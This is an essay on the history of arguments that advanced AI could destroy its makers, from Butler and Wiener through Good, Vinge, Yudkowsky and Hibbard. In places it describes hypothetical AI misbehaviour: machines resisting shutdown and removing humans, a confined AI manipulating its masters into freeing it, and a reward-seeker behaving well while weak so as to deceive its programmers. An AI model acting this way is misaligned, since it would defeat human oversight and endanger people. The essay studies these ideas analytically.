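# Could advanced AI easily destroy its creators, and does it take special insight to see the danger?

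## The two questions and the first people who raised them

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy its creators is roughly that people will build a machine more capable than they are, give it a goal that differs from the one they meant, and be killed when they get in its way. Writers had published parts of this argument before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed, and computer scientists have disputed it since at least 1960. One question is whether such a machine could kill its makers, and how easily. Another is whether it takes special insight to see the danger. Some think the danger is obvious to anyone, some think people can see it after ordinary study, and a few have suggested that only unusual minds see it.

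General AI, or AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, not just one narrow task such as playing chess. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's early term for a general AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Yudkowsky is an American writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research group, in 2000.

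These definitions leave out consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether machine intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. The danger depends only on how well a machine performs. A machine with no inner life would still be dangerous if it planned better than any general.

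### What "easily" and "special insight" can mean

Someone who says that AI could easily destroy its creators may mean that a lethal AI is easy to build by mistake, so that competent engineers with good intentions would produce one unless they took special care. They may mean that the AI could easily kill people, as a modern army could easily defeat a medieval one. Or they may mean that nothing would stop the AI in time, because its makers would notice the trouble too late or lack the power to act.

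Either of these claims can be true without the other. Nobody builds a nuclear arsenal by mistake, but an arsenal can easily kill people. A company can sell a harmful drug by mistake, and regulators can withdraw it before it does much damage. So evidence that engineers often get a machine's goal wrong doesn't settle whether the machine could kill anyone, or whether the engineers would have time to correct it.

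"Special insight" is just as loose. It can mean noticing the danger, judging how likely it is, or knowing how to avoid it. Anyone who crosses a bridge can imagine it falling, but estimating the odds takes training, and designing a bridge that stands takes more. A researcher who calls the AI danger remote may have noticed it decades ago and judged it unlikely. Telling such a person that they cannot see the problem confuses a disagreement about the odds with a failure to notice the danger.

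### The argument in four steps

Stripped of detail, the argument is this:

1. People build an AI capable enough to outplan them in most fields.
2. The AI pursues a goal that its makers did not intend.
3. People are in the way of that goal, perhaps because they could switch the machine off or because they use things it needs.
4. The AI has the means to remove them, and uses those means before anyone stops it.

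The disaster requires every step to hold, but it doesn't require a machine that hates anyone or a wicked inventor. Its probability is the probability of step 1, times that of step 2 given step 1, and so on. For illustration, someone who gives each step 80 per cent ends at about 41 per cent, while someone who gives each step 30 per cent ends at about 0.8 per cent. These two people have noticed the same danger and agree that every step is possible, but their estimates differ by a factor of about fifty.

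Doubters reject different steps of the argument. Some don't accept that machines will become capable enough to be dangerous. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected superhuman machines soon, but his *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as respected critics of machine minds. It also mentioned a minority at a 1992 workshop who suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude.

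Others accept that a machine could be that capable but deny that it would have unintended goals, because they think a machine has only the goals its programmers put there. Arthur Samuel of IBM held this view for more than twenty years. Another group denies that a wrong goal would set the machine against people. They dispute instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun argued about this thesis in 2019, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee.

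The remaining doubters reject the last step. According to Vinge, the engineer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and would be a threat, but thought that people could restrict them with rules or physical confinement and examine their results safely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson later doubted that there would be a hard takeoff, in which AI rises from human level to far beyond it too fast for anyone to respond.

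### Butler, Turing and Wiener

On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in the colony, compared the development of machinery to evolution as Darwin described it, and urged people to destroy the machines. According to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, it may be the first published argument for stopping technology to keep machines from dominating humanity.

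Butler reasoned from steam engines, but by the time Alan Turing (1951) gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer and helped to build real ones. He gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester whose regular panel, which included the philosopher Michael Polanyi, discussed each guest's talk. Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to Butler. In another talk that year, which the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. He supposed that they might keep it in its place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but added that the species would feel greatly humbled even so. In that passage he worries about a loss of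 rank, and he gives no reason why the machine should have goals its makers don't share.

Norbert Wiener gave such a reason in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave the paper as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published it in May 1960.

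He began by attacking the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program at IBM. It scored possible moves by weighting factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and between games it reviewed the record of past play and changed the weights to favour whatever had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, who could not foresee its tactics even though he had written every rule.

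Wiener next argued that people may in theory be free to criticise and correct a machine, but if it acts much faster than they can follow, their criticism will come after the damage is done. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to press it.

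The last part of Wiener's argument, about the purposes given to machines, drew on old stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener's industrial version was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills its owner's warehouses with unsaleable bottles and bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Later writers call a goal like bottle output a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Wiener's military version was a machine that learns from war games to push the nuclear button. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the nation. He concluded that anyone who uses a machine too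 fast to interrupt had better be sure of having given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

This paper already covers two of the three meanings of "easily", because its dangerous machines come about through an honest mistake and their owners find out too late. The examples Wiener's argument relies on are all machines that obey, and none needs superintelligence. The bottle factory is stupid, and the war machine is lethal only because people have connected it to the missiles. Wiener did add that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, any more than they did in a clever Greek slave with a dull Roman master, and that more capable machines would bring Butler's catastrophe nearer.

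### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. His main argument, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and yields nothing that people have not put in, apart from occasional malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that to believe otherwise, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

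This is a strong reply to the fear that machines will rebel. It is much weaker against the bottle factory, which is dangerous because its intentions are exactly the ones its owner specified in advance. Samuel also concedes a good deal by allowing for "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer who has not worked out every consequence of a rule cannot know which subsidiary intentions will follow from it. Some of his colleagues accepted the half of his dilemma that he thought absurd. Gilbert Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought a man is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since his genes program him at birth and his experience programs him after that.

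I. J. Good (1962), a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, recalled that people at computing conferences used to repeat that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He wrote that this had been useful to tell beginners but was becoming outdated now that programs played checkers and proved theorems.

Samuel (1962) maintained his position in *Artificial Intelligence*, describing the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later, in Burck's article, he gave a better argument than the one about genies. He argued that people must understand how intelligence works before they can make a machine act intelligently. Building a more capable machine requires more understanding, so its makers' control will grow along with its powers. If he is right, Wiener's gap between what the machine does and what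 its makers understand never becomes dangerous.

The argument then depends on whether capability requires understanding, and Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception. A machine as complex as the brain, built from artificial neurons that strengthen their own connections when they succeed, might act independently of people. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a device that learned to recognise letters and numbers, already worked this way on a small scale. Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate from others that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That figure cannot be right, because Burck's own numbers, 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, come to roughly $10 billion. The error hardly matters now, because the exception became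 the field's main approach without anyone copying the brain. The AI systems of the 2020s are artificial neural networks, far simpler than brains, and engineers train them without first working out how they will do what they do.

Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) drafted comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. He praised Wiener for writing calmly in 1952 that the machine's dangers were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he called the later warnings an almost paranoid obsession. By Samuel's account, though, Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed that computers would always be far less complex than brains. Samuel agreed that this gap had narrowed greatly but declared the conclusion still valid, without saying what now supported it. Wiener had also been worried before 1952. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past scares over new technology, quotes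 a draft he wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949. In it he predicted that machines would do what people asked of them and not what they ought to have asked, and he ended with the choice to "be humble and live a good life" or "be arrogant and die". The newspaper's editor rejected the draft.

### Good's proviso and Vinge's prison

In his best-known contribution, a paper that most later writers date to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention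 people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's proviso is odd because he leaves it to the machine to explain how to control it. The explanation is useful only if the machine is already honest and willing to help, which is most of what the control was supposed to ensure.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat complains that people who quote the passage usually leave out this proviso. They also leave out the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat takes the sentence literally. Good had seen early computers help win a war, and during the nuclear arms race he hoped that better machines would save humanity again.

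Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, according to Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for thirty years. Barrat talked to her after Good's death, when he visited Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had spent the last decades of his career. Barrat writes in the book that Good came to suspect that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

Good saw the danger from the start. In a 1959 lecture for IBM, he said that the intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that it would be important to give them the aim of serving people. He kept both outcomes in view for the rest of his life, but his estimate of which was more likely seems to have changed.

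Vinge, who presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, thought Good had understood the runaway but not followed it to its worst consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He listed physical human extinction as one possibility, and not necessarily the most frightening. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

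His main addition was an argument against Drexler's confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with limited communication to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. They would have about a year to think for every half minute of their masters' time, and would eventually come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would not work either, since rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition between firms and armies would favour the version without them. This second argument is harder to answer because it assumes only that rivals would rather win than be careful, while the first assumes that the machine wants to get out.

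### How rare was the thought?

The early writers influenced one another, so their agreement doesn't cleanly test whether any informed person might find the idea. Turing and Wiener both drew on Butler. Turing and Good worked together at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where, according to Barrat, they played chess and talked about intelligent machines. Vinge quoted Good at length. Some of the ideas did have separate sources. Good added the machine that designs its successor, and he traced his paper to his reading about neural networks. Wiener took his idea of a machine that follows instructions too literally from folk tales. The five writers therefore made perhaps three separate starts, those of Butler, Wiener and Good.

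The idea was copied from a farmer's letter to a radio talk to a scientific journal without losing its sense, so it does not take a rare mind to understand it. Burck opened his 1964 article for businessmen with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, a fable Wiener had used before him, and called the fear of being destroyed by one's own devices age-old. He then sorted the current worries about computers into three: unemployment, a humiliating loss of rank, and the surrender of human decisions to machines. He knew the idea that machines might destroy their makers, but did not count it among the current worries.

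Some evidence suggests that seeing the danger does take special insight. Good found it curious how seldom anyone outside science fiction made his point, and Vinge wrote that in the 1950s very few saw what was coming. Turing, Wiener and Good were also unusually gifted mathematicians, as one would expect if the insight were rare. But Good recalled that most scientists of the time denied that intelligent machinery was feasible, which suggests that few people warned about it because few thought it could be built. The sample is also poor, because later readers found these men by looking for forerunners, and nobody knows how many engineers had the same thought and forgot it.

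Samuel is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that seeing the danger takes a special mind. He was intelligent, had read Wiener, and knew the checkers program better than Wiener did. He even described the kind of machine that would prove him wrong, but he put the odds near zero. The public could find his view as easily as Wiener's. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline reporting that IBM's experts said electronic brains posed no threat of taking over.

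Pessimists Archive argues that Butler's and Wiener's prophecies both failed, and that each generation hears that this time is different. This is a fair warning against trusting an alarm because an eminent person raises it. But it has little bearing on the four steps of the argument. The machines of 1863 and 1960 could not do what the argument supposes, so the fact that they killed no one did not test it.

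The early writers said much less about how to avoid the danger than about the danger itself. Turing mentioned the power switch, Wiener told people to be sure of their purposes, and Good hoped that the machine would explain how to avoid the danger. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent superhuman machines or confine them, so he could only hope that people might still choose the initial conditions well. He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that it might not be clear which way to push.

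## Yudkowsky's change of mind, 1996 to 2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind is much better documented than Good's, for which the evidence is a friend's recollection. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky argued that people should build a superintelligence as fast as possible, but by the end of 2002 he thought his plans would have killed everyone. He described the change in 2008 in blog essays later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, and some of the emails and papers he wrote during those years survive.

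### The argument for building it fast

Yudkowsky was sixteen or seventeen when he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996. He already prized intelligence above everything else, as he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), and he decided at once to spend his life bringing the explosion about. Someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, and asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. He took this for denial. He was sure that a superintelligence would be supremely moral, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and because nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee.

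By 1997 he wanted a proof. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) he reconstructs the one he came up with, which runs roughly like this:

1. Either some things are truly right, or life is meaningless and every outcome is worth zero.
2. If every outcome is worth zero, it makes no difference what anyone does. That case drops out of the calculation, and people can act as if some things are right.
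3. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to settle what is right, so the problem is probably too hard for humans and needs a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence that discovers what is right will do it.
5. People should therefore build one. They should also hurry, because they may destroy themselves with nanotechnology first.

Yudkowsky had an answer for anyone who said that the machine would wipe out humanity. If wiping out humanity was right, he reasoned, they had no complaint, and if nothing was right, they had no grounds for saying that people shouldn't build the machine.

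The fourth step is false, and the first makes the error hard to see. Yudkowsky assumed that "right" meant "able to compel any mind that understands it". His two options therefore left out the possibility that things matter a great deal to people even though no logical argument would make every possible mind care about them. In that case, a superintelligence could reason without error and still kill everyone, which would be a real loss.

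Yudkowsky in effect valued building a superintelligence at *p* × *G*, where *p* is the probability that some moral truth compels every mind and *G* is the gain from the project if one does. That value is positive however small *p* is. Including the case he left out, in which the machine kills everyone, changes the value to *p* × *G* − *r* × *L*, where *r* is the probability of that case and *L* is the loss. If the gain and the loss are equally large, the project is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *r*, and he did not show that it was.

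### Warnings, a doubt and an insurance policy

Yudkowsky writes in the essays that he missed the danger for six years, but his emails suggest a slightly different history. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom told him on a mailing list that superintelligence might not imply morality. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that a mind could recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. He wanted the builders of a superintelligence to give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

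Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He asked how anyone would define "human", and imagined a machine that followed a rigid definition by keeping people alive for ever and forbidding them even to relieve their boredom. Wiener had the same worry about machines that grant wishes too literally. But Yudkowsky concluded from it that people should program the machine to look for the correct values, without giving it any particular ones. He admitted that if morality did not bind superintelligences there would be "a REAL problem", and said he saw no way to find out without trying it.

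So Yudkowsky had noticed the danger by 1998, at least as a possibility. But he had misjudged the odds and was willing to settle the question with an experiment that might kill everyone.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an AI that would improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". He was still in a hurry and wanted the project finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

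That same year he had his first real doubt, which he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He could easily reply from his own premises that if nothing is right, then it isn't right to respect anyone's preferences. But he kept thinking about it, partly because people with such preferences would have a motive to oppose his project, and he had liked his argument because it seemed to leave people nothing to fight over. He was also thinking of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die. Yudkowsky didn't want him to pay for something he would regret. So he began working on a backup morality that programmers could put into the machine in case it found none by itself.

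Meanwhile, Yudkowsky dismissed another warning, this one from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who had attended his talk on friendly AI. In an email of 24 October 2000, Yudkowsky paraphrased Minsky's view that an AI asked to prove the Goldbach Conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them interfering with its work. This is the third step of the argument that AI could destroy its makers, applied to a harmless goal. Yudkowsky thought the point elementary, a case of a subgoal overriding the larger goal it is meant to serve, and wrote of Minsky that he had "written him off unless something new pops up".

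Eight months later he used almost the same example himself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a sceptic describing an AI that exterminates humanity because it is turning the solar system into a computer to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, another problem about primes. He replied that the story alarms people only because they can all tell that the machine is being unfriendly. He thought the problem might go away if engineers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements. He also wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, and that failure could do unlimited harm.

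By his own later account, Yudkowsky was only taking a precaution in June 2001 in case he was wrong, although someone who read only this paper would think he had already seen the danger. He could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20 per cent chance, without giving up the plan. The institute would still start coding as soon as it had enough money, and he still didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within reach into paperclips.

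### What he understood in 2002

The turning point came while Yudkowsky was trying to write a science-fiction story, according to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). The story involved a mindless physical effect that forces a certain outcome, and so forces whatever earlier events lead to it. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the effect gave him a third thing to compare. He decided that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

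An AI of this kind uses sensor data and a model of the world to predict the outcome of each possible action. It scores those outcomes with a rule called a utility function and takes the action with the best score. Improving the model makes the machine better at achieving whatever scores highest, but it doesn't change the scoring. Such a machine could know exactly what people mean by "right" and treat it as one more fact about people, so the fourth step of the 1997 argument fails.

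Yudkowsky later thought his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with nothing to power. He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that the design was supposed to discover its purpose later, and computers and energy are useful for nearly any purpose. If so, his own design was an example of instrumental convergence.

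A reader of the essay who signed himself Roko objected that many minds, including his own, don't work by scoring outcomes, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become more inclined to do so as they modify themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't maximise a utility function but kept the insight, and part of it does survive the objection. Roko's point counts against the claim that every advanced AI will pursue some goal relentlessly. But refuting the 1997 argument requires only the weaker claim that a machine can be very capable and still have a bad goal, and Bostrom had already made that claim in 1998 with his remark about wicked people.

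Another commenter, Shane, couldn't see what the fuss was about. He suggested this might be because he had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms.

The case is weak evidence about the danger itself, because Yudkowsky never had a working program. He says he can discuss what his old designs would have done only to the extent that they were coherent. The episode does show that a well-meaning designer can choose a disastrous goal even while thinking hard about morality.

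### Fear of rivals

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks why he kept going after he began to worry about friendliness. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car crashes kill people but doesn't wear a seat belt, because his own death isn't quite real to him. Yudkowsky did wear a seat belt, but he had grown up with such faith in technology that he thought of the future as indestructible, and had not felt "that Nature was allowed to kill me". In late 2002 he finally felt it, and concluded that he should stop and admit that he didn't know how to build a safe AI.

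Yudkowsky thinks other AI builders are in the state he was in before he changed his mind. They can easily picture their company running out of money, or a headline announcing that someone else has solved the problem. When someone asks them to slow down for safety, they answer that a more careless project will overtake them. He suspects that they fear being overtaken but not killing six billion people by their own mistake. A researcher who admits to not being ready to write code also loses standing among colleagues and funders, which is another reason not to dwell on the possibility of such a mistake.

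He grants that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and his diagnosis rests mainly on his memory of himself. It also proves less than it seems to, since people who take the danger seriously may fear rivals because they think the rivals will handle it worse. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, made that argument in the comments.

### Legg's and Goertzel's objections

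Legg thought it risky to solve the whole problem of friendliness before building a powerful AI. He wrote that Yudkowsky would probably miss important things without a concrete design to study. The work would also take longer than building the first general AI, so someone else would build it first.

Yudkowsky replied that friendliness cannot be added to a finished machine. He argued that a researcher looking for a friendly AI is looking for a general AI, but has ruled out most possible designs as unstable. He compared the problem to a blank wall that one either gets over or doesn't, whatever rivals are doing, and said one can't see the wall properly while watching them.

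Legg answered that this didn't address his point. A small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, so it was unlikely to finish first, and if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts, even when they expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he would prefer one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He advised making the first powerful AI as safe as possible, because it was likely to be the one that mattered.

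Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, sided with Yudkowsky. He compared the task to finding a 150-bit key. Someone who has 100 of the bits gains nothing by discovering ten more at the last minute, because about a trillion combinations remain. He said that a plan with a known 1 per cent chance of working would be worth using if disaster were otherwise nearly certain, but that the builder must have some reason to believe the 1 per cent figure. When he insisted that nature doesn't care whether people did their best, Legg used the point against him, replying that "if somebody else launches the first AGI, it kills you just the same".

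Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether safety comes in degrees. If partial precautions lower the chance of disaster, Legg's advice is sound, and Yudkowsky's patience may let someone careless build the machine first. But if an almost safe design is as deadly as one that is far from safe, partial precautions don't help. Neither man had evidence for his answer, and Nesov's key is only an analogy. Both sides assumed that the machine could kill everyone.

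Ben Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, made a milder objection. He said trying to understand the issues before writing code was ordinary theoretical AI research, and he was glad someone was doing it. But he doubted big breakthroughs would come from theory alone. If a practical project made one, he said, people like Yudkowsky could help decide what to do next. Yudkowsky asked in reply who else was doing theoretical research and still meant to build a general AI eventually. He thought the other theorists had given up on that and were working on narrow AI.

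### Was it hard to see?

Yudkowsky was clever and thought about little else, yet he took six years to reach the conclusion, which suggests that the danger is hard to see. On the other hand, his error takes a paragraph to explain, and at least three people raised the point with him, without needing a new theory, before he accepted it.

Yudkowsky attributes his mistake mainly to motive. He writes that he was good at refuting arguments and would have found the gap in his own if he had disliked its conclusion. He asked whether he was allowed to believe conclusions he liked and whether he was forced to believe those he didn't. But motive can't be the whole explanation, because by 2000 he wanted to protect people like Atkins and still needed two more years of work to understand what his designs would do. This fits the view that people can see the danger after ordinary study, if they are willing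 to do it.

The dates are uncertain. Yudkowsky wrote the essays six years afterwards, says he can't bear to reread his old work, and admits he isn't sure of the order of events. One commenter remembered the change happening about a year earlier. The new view was certainly in place by May 2004, when Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than AI.

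Yudkowsky also had a stake in this story, because in 2008 he worked for a donation-funded institute that did the slow theoretical work the story supports. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critique of his track record, gives evidence that he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. If so, the young enthusiast and the man who published the bleak "AGI Ruin" in 2022 were more alike than the story of his conversion implies. The critic later said that he should have either dropped his claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

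In the 2008 comments, a reader called Yvain wondered whether Yudkowsky must have contempt for his competitors if he expected to beat them while they raced ahead. Yudkowsky answered, "generalizing from one data point", that his self of 2000 was about as clever and knowledgeable as anyone could be while still charging towards an unfriendly AI. He wrote that there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be, and still be that stupid". He hoped that anyone able to build such an AI would see the danger and stop in time.

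William_Quixote, a later commenter, found little comfort in this. Intelligent people can have different values, he wrote, and some are willing to take large risks with other people's lives. Others work for institutions that push them to act against their own judgement. Legg's case also counts against Yudkowsky's hope, because Legg could see that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone and still thought the sensible course was to work on the first one.

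## An AI trained to make people happy: Hibbard and Yudkowsky, 2001 to 2006

Yudkowsky's early plans were too vague for anyone to say exactly how they would have gone wrong. When he wanted a clearer example of a well-meant design that would kill its makers, he used one by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard already thought superintelligent machines could be dangerous, and he meant his design as a safeguard.

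In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the periodical *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard described an AI trained to make people happy. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He didn't think rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, would control them. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes as a lawyer might.

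Hibbard wanted to give machines something like emotions instead of rules. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser into a much more capable machine as its basic value. The capable machine would learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever earned a reward and avoiding whatever earned a penalty. Happy people would be the reward and unhappy people the penalty.

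Hibbard had looked for ways this could fail. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He also said the machine must have no interests of its own, and he wanted regulations requiring every intelligent machine to love all humans.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky first argued about those regulations. In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard wrote that companies would give their machines the goal of profit and governments would give theirs the goal of power, so a public agency had to monitor them. Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem was people doing it by accident. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written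 them from scratch. If that is right, inspectors cannot make up for a builder's lack of insight. Hibbard saw contempt for the general public in the institute's attitude.

### From happiness to tiny pictures

In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Nick Bostrom was editing. Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's proposal and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

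Hibbard wanted people to be happy, but the machine's reward depends on what a recogniser makes of their faces and voices. The recogniser's verdict is therefore a proxy goal, like the bottle output of Wiener's factory. The disaster would happen like this:

1. Engineers train the recogniser on examples that they have labelled as happy or not happy. The examples come from the world as it is while the machine is weak.
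2. The recogniser learns a rule that fits the examples. The rule also gives verdicts on things that nobody has shown it, and it accepts some that the engineers would have rejected.
3. The weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people. It behaves well, and the engineers conclude that the design works.
4. The machine becomes far more capable and learns to build things out of molecules. It can now produce objects that the recogniser accepts, at much less cost than making people happy.
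5. It produces as many of them as it can, and it uses the material and space that people need to live.

The engineers can't correct the rule at step 2 by waiting for the machine to make a mistake. Yudkowsky explained to Hibbard by email that a young machine cannot make molecular pictures, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that the pictures are not smiles. Once it can make them, it makes so many that people's frowns count for very little.

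There are about 8 billion human faces, so if a recogniser gives each smile one point, the whole human race can score at most 8 billion points. A cubic metre of material has room for 10¹⁸ pictures of smiles if each takes up a cube one micrometre across. At one point each, those pictures would score 125 million times as much as all of humanity. Even if the recogniser gave each picture only a millionth of a point, the cubic metre would still score 125 times as much.

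Averaging doesn't solve the problem if the machine counts the pictures as people. Eight billion people in complete despair would lower the average happiness of 10¹⁸ smiling "people" by less than one part in a hundred million. But if the recogniser gives the pictures no points, making them doesn't raise the machine's score. The arithmetic shows that a small error would matter a great deal in a powerful machine, but not that the recogniser would make the error.

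A reader of Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), the blog essay that gives his fullest version of the argument, pointed out that at step 3 a machine that counts smiles would gain almost nothing by pleasing its programmers, compared with what it could gain later by making copies of smiling faces. Its main reason to behave well while weak would therefore be to deceive them. If so, good behaviour in tests would be no evidence that the machine was safe.

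### The tank that might not have existed

Yudkowsky illustrated the second step with a story about researchers training a neural network to find camouflaged tanks for the US Army. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

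In their 2006 emails, both men discussed this as a real experiment. Two years later, Yudkowsky wrote that he had come across several versions of the story, had never found an original source, and didn't know whether it was true. The story is therefore a parable and gives no evidence of how often such failures happen.

The general point is sound without it. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⥵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to the number of possible images. An enormous number of these sortings fit any realistic set of labelled photographs but disagree about photographs outside the set. How the machine learns determines which sorting it picks. Success in training predicts later success only if the later cases come from the same source as the training cases, and a machine that can rearrange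 matter will meet cases that don't.

### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard thought the smiley-face story contradicted itself. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he wrote that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He told Yudkowsky that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person.

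Yudkowsky answered that a program can easily tell two things apart by checking whether their image files are identical. The important question is which group the machine puts them in. Nothing in a photograph marks it as a good example of happiness, so a superintelligence could see every difference between a face and a picture of a face and still count both as smiles. A person sorting paintings would likewise say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, even though she is only paint.

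Hibbard then made a better argument. People need to agree on how to classify things, and they agree well enough to understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them, and people agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. Their agreement would give the machine the information that the training photographs lack.

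It also fitted a change Hibbard had made in 2004, when he decided that the recogniser should keep learning. People would continue to correct how it recognised happiness, and the corrected recogniser would reward the machine's other behaviour. He told Yudkowsky that he now repudiated the fixed version and that critics should address the new one.

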